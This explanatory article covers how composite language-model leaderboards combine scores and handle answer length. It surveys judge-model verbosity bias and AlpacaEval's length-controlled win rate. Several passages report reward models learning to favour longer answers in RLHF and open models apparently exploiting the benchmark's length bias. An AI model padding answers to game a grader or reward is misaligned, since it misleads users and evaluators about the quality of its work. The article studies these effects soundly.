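# Ranking language models on several qualities with a penalty for long answers

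## How several scores become one ranking, and where length enters

A composite ranking orders language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by combining two or more scores for each. One score might measure how often a model's answers are correct, and another how clearly it explains them. Most people know these rankings as leaderboards. They matter commercially as well as scientifically. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model's place on a leaderboard is correlated with its commercial adoption.

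Human and automatic graders often give longer answers higher marks even when the content is no better, a tendency known as length bias. Several ranking systems therefore apply a length penalty, meaning any rule that lowers a model's score or rank for longer answers. Other choices in how the ranking is built can change which model comes first even before the penalty is applied.

Governments and international bodies were merging statistics into composite indices to rank countries on competitiveness or sustainability long before anyone ranked language models. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the process in ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results. The core process for language models is shorter: choosing the components, normalising them, weighting them, combining them and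 sorting the models by the combined score.

### Components and the graders behind them

A component is one of the scores in the composite. The OECD handbook advises builders to define what they want to measure before looking at the data they have, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured".

Some component scores come from tests with known answers, where the score is the share a model gets right. Open-ended answers must be graded, sometimes with a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points. A rubric for a question about a child's fever might award five points for naming the warning signs and three for explaining when to see a doctor. Human graders are slow and expensive, so another language model, called a judge model, often does the grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared judge models with 58 experts and thousands of members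 of the public. Strong judge models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. However, high agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, which would itself increase agreement.

A grader can also look at two answers side by side and pick the better one. The natural summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with a tie usually counting as half. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60%. But a win rate depends on the opposition, so 60% against weak models may be a worse record than 45% against strong ones.

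The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each competitor i a positive strength πᵢ and predicting each comparison from the strengths of the two sides:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model of strength 3 should thus beat a model of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. With λ = log π,

log [P / (1 − P)] = λᵢ − λⱼ

where P is the probability that i beats j. Many leaderboards print λ on the scale of the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning.

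Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who documented it in 1928 in work on chess, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. They also set out its central assumption, that odds multiply. If A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 6 to 1, even if A and C have never met. The formula therefore cannot represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

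A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. These strengths are finite only if, however the competitors are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. According to its *FAQ*, Arena uses this method to rank models from the votes of website visitors, who choose between two anonymous answers. It does so partly because the Bradley–Terry model is easy to extend with further features, which Arena uses to control for style. Simple averages sometimes work just as well. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on building interactive data dashboards, found the same order from Bradley–Terry strengths and from average win rates.

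### Scales, weights and the rule that combines them

The rest of the explanation uses three invented models as examples. Each model has a typical answer length and three component scores, each out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 60 | 4,000 |
| B | 78 | 76 | 74 | 2,000 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 75 | 1,500 |

Model A writes long answers that cover nearly everything but are hard to follow. Model C writes brief, accurate answers that leave things out. Model B performs evenly across the qualities.

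Normalisation puts components on a common scale, and it is plainly necessary when one of them is a percentage and another an Elo rating. The OECD handbook describes nine methods. One replaces each score by its rank. Another, the z-score, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Min–max normalisation subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so that the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1. A variant in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the development of a language model, uses two reference scores in place of the lowest and highest observed ones:

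z = (s − f) / (h − f)

where s is the model's raw score, f the lower reference and h the upper. A score above the upper reference simply comes out above 1. The developers raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and they accordingly warn that composites are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

Even though all three components in the example already run from 0 to 100, the choice of whether to normalise them affects the ranking. In raw points the arithmetic means are 76.7 for A, 76.0 for B and 75.0 for C. After min–max normalisation they are 0.39, 0.49 and 0.67, which reverses the order. In raw points, A's 30-point lead over C on completeness outweighs its deficits of 10 on accuracy and 15 on clarity. Min–max stretches the narrow range of clarity scores until a 15-point gap there counts as much as the 30-point gap on completeness. The OECD handbook warns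 of this effect on components whose values lie close together. Raw points have the opposite bias, since a component on which the models differ widely dominates one on which they score similarly, whatever the official weights.

Each of those weights is its component's share of the composite, and together they add up to one. Most builders make them equal. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, a lack of evidence that any metric deserves more weight than the others. That is reasonable, though the OECD handbook notes that equal weighting is still a choice of weights and can hide the lack of any basis for choosing them. Equal weights can also count the same quality twice when two components measure nearly the same thing.

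In the example, any model can come first, depending on the weights. Suppose one component gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. C comes first with 78.8 if accuracy gets half, A with 80.0 if completeness does, and B with 75.5 if clarity does.

According to the OECD handbook, the weights in a weighted mean set how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another, not how important each quality is. With a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 on clarity, a model that loses one point of accuracy and gains two points of clarity keeps the same overall score. This is called compensation, because a strong component makes up for a weak one.

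How much compensation a ranking allows depends on its combining rule, the formula that turns the components into one number or one order. The arithmetic mean allows full compensation. In the handbook's example, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators has the same arithmetic mean, 6, as a country that scores 6 on all of them. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, gives the uneven country 2.14 and the even one 6. Under the geometric mean, one more point on a weak indicator raises the uneven country's composite by 19%, while one more point on any indicator raises the even country's by only 4%.

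The effect is smaller for the invented models, but it is large enough to put B first. A scores 60 on clarity and 90 on completeness, so one point of clarity now counts one and a half times as much for A as one point of completeness. The geometric means are 75.6, 76.0 and 74.0.

The harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, penalizes low scores even more. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that take images as well as text, uses it for that reason and notes that a component's effective weight varies inversely with the square of its score. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how models perform on very long inputs, gives the example of a model that scores 90, 90 and 30. Its arithmetic mean is 70 and its harmonic mean is 54 (the paper prints 50.6, which does not match its own formula).

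The geometric mean also keeps the order of models the same if every model's score on one component is multiplied by the same number. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) relies on this when it combines energy use over seven components. One coding benchmark with long outputs accounted for 27–36% of the variation between set-ups under a plain sum, while no component accounted for more than 20% under the geometric mean.

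Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that a ranking should not always let high scores offset low ones. They imagine a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factuality, yet has an arithmetic mean of 0.79. When failure on one quality spoils another, they argue, the composite should not exceed the lowest score, since a coherent falsehood is still false. They do not raise this objection when qualities are independent, such as performance in English and in Spanish. One objection to using the minimum is that it would judge a model that excels on nine components by its one failure. Gilda and Gilda reply that the minimum is only the most cautious of a range of rules, and that the real abuse is using the arithmetic mean without saying that it was a choice. Their distinction works well for accuracy and clarity, because a clear explanation of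 a wrong answer is worth little. But unless the builder normalises the scores carefully, nearly every model will score lowest on the hardest test, and a composite based on the minimum will amount to a ranking on that test.

Other rules ignore the scores and use only each model's rank on each component. One such rule, the mean rank, averages those ranks. C is first on accuracy and clarity and third on completeness, so its mean rank is 1.67. A has 2.00 and B has 2.33, so C ranks first overall.

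| Combining rule | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 76.7 | 76.0 | 75.0 | A |
| Geometric mean | 75.6 | 76.0 | 74.0 | B |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.67 | C |

Mean rank is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that awards points by position. Gordienko and colleagues note that without ties it gives the same order as mean win rate, a common rule on leaderboards. Mean rank resists outliers and needs no further normalisation, but it ignores the size of each lead, so C's one-point lead over B on clarity counts as much as A's 14-point lead over B on completeness.

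With rank rules, adding or removing a losing option can also change the winner. In an example that the OECD handbook takes from the theorist Peter Fishburn, seven indicators rank four countries, and the Borda points come to 13 for a, 12 for b, 11 for c and 6 for d. Removing d changes the points to 6 for a, 7 for b and 8 for c, which reverses the order of the other three. This is a problem for a leaderboard that adds and retires models every month.

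The last step is sorting, which always produces a first place, even when the gap between models is noise. Arena now prints a rank spread beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and found two models tied at the top with 79.2%. Their plausible positions ranged from first to sixth, and 13 models belonged in the leading group. The leading group had more than one model on 12 of the study's 14 benchmarks.

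### How much the choices matter in practice

An invented example can make any rule look decisive, so real rankings are tested with sensitivity analysis, which rebuilds the ranking under other defensible choices and checks which positions change. The OECD handbook does this for 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations composite index. With equal weights, South Korea comes 5th under the arithmetic mean, 16th under the geometric mean, and 9th under a rule that only counts the indicators on which one country beats another. The full analysis repeatedly draws the normalisation, weights and combining rule at random and records how much each country's rank varies.

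Language model rankings have proved steadier, at least in the recent papers that checked. *ATLAS* replaced its harmonic mean with an arithmetic or a geometric one, and none of the 26 models moved more than three places. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, stayed at or above 0.995. *FinTrace* (2026), which ranks 13 models on financial tasks, dropped each of its nine metrics in turn, rebalanced them, and replaced the mean with the median. The same three models stayed at the top throughout. This is probably because models that do well on one component tend to do well on the others, so changing the rule mostly affects close rivals and models with uneven scores.

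The top models in a ranking are often close. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of whether models adjust how confidently they write when a prompt asks them to, found the same top four under every composite rule it tried, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. The published rule put DeepSeek-V3.2 first, while the main component alone put Gemma-3-27B first. Two rankings can have a high rank correlation and still disagree about first place. In a table of 26 models, swapping the top two lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.9993.

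### Length, verbosity and what a penalty does

An answer's length includes all its text, but only the text beyond what the question needs is verbosity. Four thousand characters may be just enough to compare two cancer treatments, while two hundred are too many to name the capital of France. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) counts anything beyond the minimal sufficient answer as verbosity and tests models on prompts for which a brief reply is ideal.

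Measuring verbosity requires judging how much of an answer was necessary, and graders easily fall back on length instead. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes instructions for a judge model that scores verbosity from 0 to 4. The instructions define the score as the gap between actual and necessary length, but they also forbid a 0 or 1 for any very long answer, however much detail the question required. In a written review of its mistakes, the judge model attributed them to raw length and too little attention to whether the detail was needed. A model's account of its own errors is weak evidence of their cause, but this one is consistent with the instructions.

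Most penalties are based on length because it is easy to measure. Suppose a ranking takes the arithmetic means of the three models and deducts 1.5 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. A is 2,000 characters over, so it loses 6 points and falls to 70.7. B and C lose nothing, so B comes first with 76.0. If the rule also adds 1.5 points for every 500 characters below 2,000, C gains 1.5 points and comes first with 76.5.

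Even a very small penalty would have moved A out of first place. A leads B by two-thirds of a point and is four steps of 500 characters over the length threshold, so the break-even penalty, at which they tie, is about 0.17 points per step, a ninth of the penalty in the example. In the two-way version, C overtakes B once the rate passes 1 point per step. If the threshold were 4,000 characters, with no bonus for brevity, no model would lose points and A would stay first.

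A length penalty overlaps with the completeness score. Some of A's extra text presumably helped it score 90 for completeness, and the penalty lowers A's overall score for that text as well as for padding. The penalty therefore partly acts like a lower weight on completeness, an effect the published weights don't reflect.

Subtraction is only one of the ways in which a ranking can treat length:

- It can ignore length, which leaves A first under the arithmetic mean.
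- It can report length beside the score, so that readers see 76.7 points at 4,000 characters and decide for themselves whether the extra reading is worth it.
- It can subtract points for length, at a fixed rate and usually above some threshold.
- It can remove length by regression, estimating how far length sways the grader and then predicting the result for answers of equal length.
- It can count narrow wins by longer answers as ties, so that A would get no credit for beating B by less than a point with twice the text.
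- It can allow a set length per fact, so that an answer with ten relevant facts may run to ten times the allowance before the excess costs anything.

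## Do graders reward longer answers? Experiments from 2023 to 2026

A length penalty corrects a ranking only if its graders overrate long answers. People who vote on answers also tend to favor longer ones, and a rubric gives a longer answer more chances to score, but most controlled experiments test judge models that compare two answers. In a padding test, researchers lengthen an answer without adding information and check whether the judge now prefers it. In a truncation test, they cut a complete answer short and check whether the judge prefers the complete version. A judge that always picked the longer text would pass every truncation test but fail every padding test, so a good truncation result means little unless the judge also does well on padding.

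### The first experiments

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* included an early test of padding. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original, so a five-item list grew to ten items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only two. The judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they were not just guessing. The sample was small, though, and few real answers contain such obvious repetition.

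Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, looked at ordinary answers instead. They had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and did so almost every time when the gap in length was large. They note that this doesn't prove a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

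They therefore turned to a collection of conversations in which people had already chosen the more helpful of two, and checked where the judge departed from the human choice. Their measure is a difference between two error rates:

bias = P(judge disagrees | person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | person chose the longer)

A positive value means the judge's disagreements lean towards the longer answer. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the same difference, written in terms of accuracy, for models that judge answers about images.

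The measure is flawed because ordinary human mistakes show up in it as bias in the judge. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 70 of 100 pairs, people pick the wrong answer a fifth of the time, and the judge is perfect. People then choose the longer answer 62 times, and the judge disagrees with 6 of those choices, or 10%. They choose the shorter answer 38 times, and the judge disagrees with 14, or 37%. The perfect judge would score 0.27, the difference between the two rates, which is not far below GPT-4's score. People did tend to prefer the longer answer in this collection, so human error may well have affected the scores in this way. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is safer evidence, since both judged the same kind of material against the same human choices.

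*AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade spoken answers, largely avoids this problem by looking only at pairs that people had rated as equal. Every judge preferred the longer answer more often. Yet the bias hardly changed the ranking of the models that gave the answers, with a correlation above 0.9. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias did not favour particular models. A length bias reorders models on a leaderboard only if some of them habitually write more than others.

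### Padding and truncation with the judges of 2025

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran both kinds of test on five judge models between April and June 2025. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the judges, wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions and then an expanded version that elaborated without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The two versions are supposed to have the same content, so the correct verdict is a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer, minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. A judge that picks the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 10 times, with 10 ties, scores +0.40.

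Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. Claude's score is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance.

The judges' preference for length depended on the prompt as well as the model. When Soumik asked them to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4 from −0.12 to +0.06. When the prompt also included a rubric and the judges saw the answers in both orders, the figures were +0.28 and +0.14. All five judges favoured the longer answer under that prompt, even though the prompt brought three of them, including Claude, noticeably closer to human verdicts on ordinary answers. Leaderboard designers who use a judge from a published test but write their own prompt can't assume that it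 will have the same preference for length.

The padding pairs have two weaknesses. In 16 of the 50, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Elaboration can also help a reader even when it adds no facts, so a tie is less clearly correct than it was for the repeated lists. Formatting may explain some of the apparent length bias in ordinary answers, because four of the five judges preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose more strongly than they preferred either length.

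In the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 long answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, ending each at a sentence boundary. With the basic prompt, the judges picked the complete answer in 88–100% of the pairs. They were right to prefer the longer text here, so a ranking that removed every association between length and score would deny complete answers some of the credit they deserve. Saito and colleagues, who borrow their measure from fairness research, similarly argue that a grader should take verbosity into account, although it should ignore race and gender. However, the truncation result is only weak evidence that judges can recognise completeness in general, because the loss of more than half an answer's text is much easier to notice than a single missing warning in a medical answer.

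### Near-zero correlations for the same judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a much more reassuring result in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they audited 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers. They measured bias without padding any answers, using the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. This correlation is 0 when length does not help predict the winner, and it was below 0.011 for every judge.

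All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21:

| Judge | Padding test, Soumik (−1 to 1) | Correlation, Norman and colleagues (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The choice of models therefore can't explain the disagreement. The two columns measure different things. A padding test changes an answer's length and is meant to keep its content fixed, while a correlation over ordinary answers mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything that varies with it. A perfectly fair judge will show a positive correlation if better models write longer answers, and a judge that favors padding may show none if the longer answers happen to be worse.

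On MT-Bench, the better models wrote longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, found that length correlated strongly with win rate on this benchmark, whether the judges were human annotators or GPT-4. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 usually gave the longer answer and won, while Llama and Alpaca usually gave the shorter one and lost. Norman's judges agreed with the human verdicts on 79–85% of the pairs that people had not called a tie, so their verdicts should correlate with length too, whether or not the judges are biased.

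It is unclear why the correlations are so low. Some judges may penalize length just enough to cancel its link with quality, but it would be strange for 21 models from nine providers to do so this exactly. Another possible explanation is a calculation error. The audit presented each pair in both orders, and if the length difference kept its sign when the answers swapped places, the two halves would cancel for any consistent judge, however biased. This is a guess that could be checked against the raw verdicts.

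Norman and colleagues contrast their result with studies from 2023, in which they say such effects accounted for 20–40% of the variance. They cite *Style over Substance*, by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji, among the studies of style and length from that period. But their own results are correlations, which must be squared to be compared with shares of variance. The largest of the 21 correlations, squared, gives about 0.01% of the variance, and a fall from 20–40% to 0.01% in three years would be extraordinary.

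Norman and his co-authors used one set of instructions for all the judges and don't claim that verbosity bias has disappeared elsewhere. Together, the two studies support the fairly narrow conclusion that some widely used judges of 2025 favoured padded text when the content was about equal, by an amount that depended on the model and the prompt. How often this decided a comparison between ordinary answers is unknown.

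### The newest judges mark padding down

Neither the repeated-list test nor the usual method of padding a worse answer can detect a bias against padding. A judge with this bias will reject the padded answer, and the researchers will count that verdict as correct. The bias shows up as an error only when the better answer is padded.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used 500 maths and science questions, each with two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo added redundant sentences to the worse answer in one version of the test and to the better answer in the other. The judges, two older models and five from 2026, were told not to let length influence the verdict. The table shows how padding changed the padded answer's share of verdicts, in percentage points.

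| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding wherever it appeared, but all five of the 2026 judges marked it down. The effect was far larger than noise, since at most 3% of verdicts changed when the researchers sent the same prompt twice. The instruction to ignore length evidently didn't make the judges indifferent to length. The instruction may even have contributed to the reversal, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no version without the instruction.

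This counts as a bias only if the padded answer was still the better one. It was originally better because it was clearer, and redundant sentences make a text less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed more than length, and they did not have people judge the pairs again.

The small numbers in the middle column don't rule out a mild preference for longer answers. Before any padding, the 2026 judges already preferred the better answer in 94–98% of cases. In those cases, padding the worse answer could change the verdict only if it outweighed a difference in quality that the judge had already detected. A mild preference for length could be too weak to do that and still decide comparisons between answers of equal quality, which is where Soumik found it in older models.

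Even so, the result is a reason not to add a length penalty out of habit. If the judge already lowers a model's score for padding, the penalty lowers it again for the same sentences. That would be reasonable only if the builder wanted brevity to count for more than it already does in the judge's scores. The evidence comes from maths and science questions with a definite answer, so a builder who ranks models on advice or creative writing would need to run both padding tests on that material.

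New judges differ in how they respond to padding. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing out a verdict. Padding the better answer lowered its score by 14 percentage points with the model D1 but raised it by 5 points with Clef Flash.

### Training a model against a biased grader

Length bias does more damage when developers use the biased grader to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a number, r. Saito and colleagues set out the quantity that this fitting minimises, which for a single pair is

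loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with r as the strength on the logarithmic scale. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a higher r.

If people chose longer answers more often than the content justified, the reward model can reduce its loss by giving points for length. Suppose it gives 0.2 points for every 100 superfluous words. A language model that learns to add 500 superfluous words to its answers gains one point, and its predicted win rate against its earlier version rises from 50% to 73%, although its answers are no better. A leaderboard whose grader has the same bias will count the extra words as an improvement in quality.

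Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising for length was a significant factor behind the gains from RLHF, according to *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024). Some of those gains may still be real, since longer answers can also be more complete. But a higher win rate after training is poor evidence of better answers unless the comparison takes length into account.

Developers can also replace the human choices with those of a judge model, which cost Saito and colleagues about $0.05 per comparison, against an estimated $0.75 for a person. The trained model then picks up the judge's bias toward longer or shorter answers. With the judges of 2026, that could mean answers that are too short. Lukassen and colleagues note that small shifts matter more in training than in a ranking, because the reward can change even when the verdict doesn't. When the better answer was padded,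 the probability that a typical decision model gave it fell by 0.06, and the probability from one model, Jev, fell by 0.16. Training a language model on those probabilities would reward it for cutting text, and it might cut useful detail along with the padding.

### Verbose answers are often less accurate

Zhang and colleagues studied accuracy rather than graders' preferences, and found that a model's verbose answers were usually less accurate than its concise ones. They define "verbosity compensation" as producing text that could be shorter without losing information, even though the prompt asked for a concise answer. They compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure.

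One study tested 14 models on five sets of questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. The prompt asked for a single phrase if possible, and any response of more than three tokens (words or pieces of words) counted as verbose. Typical verbose responses repeated the question, listed several candidates, or stayed vague. For example, one model was asked for the size of a dataset and answered that it was very large instead of giving the correct answer, 3029.

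GPT-4o gave verbose responses to 29% of the questions on average, ranging from 15% on one set to 50% on another. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that appear in the response. Recall tends to favour longer responses because they have more chances to include the right words. Concise responses still scored 12 points higher on average across the models and question sets. The largest gap was 28 points, for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers. In a few cases verbose responses did better, by up to 9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash on questions about books and films.

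These figures compare responses to different questions, and a hard question can make a model both more verbose and less accurate. The figures therefore don't show that extra words make an answer wrong. Measures of the models' uncertainty also rose with response length, which fits the idea that difficulty causes both the verbosity and the errors. If it does, forcing a model to be brief would shorten its answers without making them more accurate.

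The three-token limit also makes this an extreme test. A correct response such as "It was Jakeem Grant" would count as verbose, while answers in most rankings that penalise length run to hundreds of words. A smaller experiment on step-by-step reasoning is somewhat closer to those rankings. A response counted as verbose if any step exceeded ten tokens, and concise responses again scored higher, by 11 to 25 points for two models on two sets of 100 questions. But a long explanation that a patient or programmer has asked for differs from these responses, and its length may reflect what the question needs.

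Verbosity is a useful warning sign, at least for short factual questions. When a weaker model gave a verbose response, Zhang and colleagues passed the question to a stronger, more expensive model. This produced better answers than choosing between the two models at random at the same average cost.

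## AlpacaEval: removing length by regression

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that grew out of work on Alpaca, a small instruction-following model from Stanford. It scores models only by their win rate against a fixed opponent. Since 2024 its leaderboard has ranked models by a corrected win rate, an estimate of how often each model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. Someone building a composite ranking could apply the same correction to any win rate in it.

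### The prompts, the baseline and the judge

The current version, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 prompts from five existing collections, most of them fairly simple. The baseline is the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The same model is the judge, so it compares its own answers with those of the model under test. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the program shuffles the order of the two answers and has the judge name the better one in a single token. The program then uses the probability that the judge gave to each option, so a narrow preference might count as 0.55 of a win instead of a whole one. The win rate is the average over all the prompts.

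The first version of AlpacaEval made no correction for length, partly because people seemed to prefer longer answers, as the judge did. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, paid crowd workers chose the longer one 64% of the time, and that version's GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority of workers in 62.2% of cases, only slightly less often than a single worker did (65.7%). AlpacaEval's developers suspect that these results reflect how they collected the votes more than a real human preference for length.

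The shared bias toward long answers could do harm once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, because developers could raise their scores simply by making their models wordier. A crowd worker's mild preference for long answers does little damage when nobody is tailoring answers to that worker.

### The regression

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers had the same length as the baseline's. They estimated it with a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability:

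P(m beats b) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and σ is the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability in RLHF. The length difference d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of d.

The first term, θₘ − θ_b, is the difference in strength between the two models, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The last term allows for the difficulty of the prompt, since the baseline might, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks. Each prompt x has a difficulty γₓ, and ψ describes how a model's results vary with it. The regression includes difficulty to make the other estimates more precise, not because it is a bias to remove.

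The middle term is the effect of length, and φ sets its size. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero but flattens out towards −1 and 1. A length lead of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and anything beyond three gives practically 1. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because extra length should matter less and less. A judge may well prefer 400 words to 200, but the step from 2,000 to 2,200 is unlikely to have the same effect. With φ = 0.6 and no tanh, a model whose answers were five standard deviations longer than those of an equally strong rival would have a predicted win rate of 95%. With tanh, the prediction cannot exceed 64.6%.

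To remove the effect of length, they set d to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the middle term vanishes:

corrected win rate = 100 × average over prompts of σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

Suppose two models are equally strong and prompt difficulty makes no difference, so the first and last terms are zero. If φ is 0.6 and the tested model's answer is typically one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × 0.762 = 0.457. The raw win rate is then σ(0.457), or 61.2%, and the corrected win rate is σ(0), or 50%.

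A second model is better and writes briefly, with a strength advantage of 0.3 over the baseline and a length term of −0.457. Its raw win rate is σ(−0.157), or 46.1%, well below the wordy model's 61.2%. Its corrected win rate is σ(0.3), or 57.4%, which is higher than the wordy model's corrected rate.

The corrected figures still behave like win rates, in that the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself and the two sides of any comparison add up to 100%. Dividing a win rate by length, a more obvious correction, would generally break both properties. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the prompts once, from all the models together, and fitted the other terms for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the published scores of the others.

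### How well the correction worked

A score that is robust to padding should barely change when the same model writes longer or shorter answers. Dubois and colleagues gave several models the 805 prompts three times: unchanged, with a request to be as concise as possible without losing necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate: detailed / standard / concise | Corrected win rate: detailed / standard / concise |
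|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3 / 50.0 / 22.9 | 51.6 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23.2 / 15.8 / 9.4 | 33.8 / 30.2 / 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 / 15.7 / 9.2 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 18.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 / 18.3 / 13.7 | 23.2 / 23.7 / 23.0 |

The baseline's score moved by 41 points before the correction and by 10 points after it. Across the models, the standard deviation of the three scores, relative to their size, fell from 25% to 10%. (AlpacaEval's documentation gives about 21% and 6%.)

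The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but much less well for Claude 2.1, whose scores still varied by 12 points, down from 15. With the standard prompt, Claude 2.1 was five points behind the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but when asked for more detail it drew level, even on the corrected score. Some of the remaining variation may be deserved, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

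Dubois and colleagues also compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), which is based on human votes. Removing the effect of length raised the rank correlation over 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. The gain narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

The 0.98 also depends on which models are compared. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reported a correlation of 0.908 for 20 leading models, against 0.941 for Arena-Hard, the rival benchmark it introduced. A ranking can get a high correlation by separating strong models from very weak ones, which is harder when most of the weak ones are gone. LMSYS did not report the correlation without the length correction for those 20 models, so its test doesn't show whether the correction helped.

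On the leaderboard of March 2024, the correction mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write less than the baseline's average of 2,049 characters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. A version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel, which averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias, though the pattern isn't enough to establish whether anyone did so on purpose.

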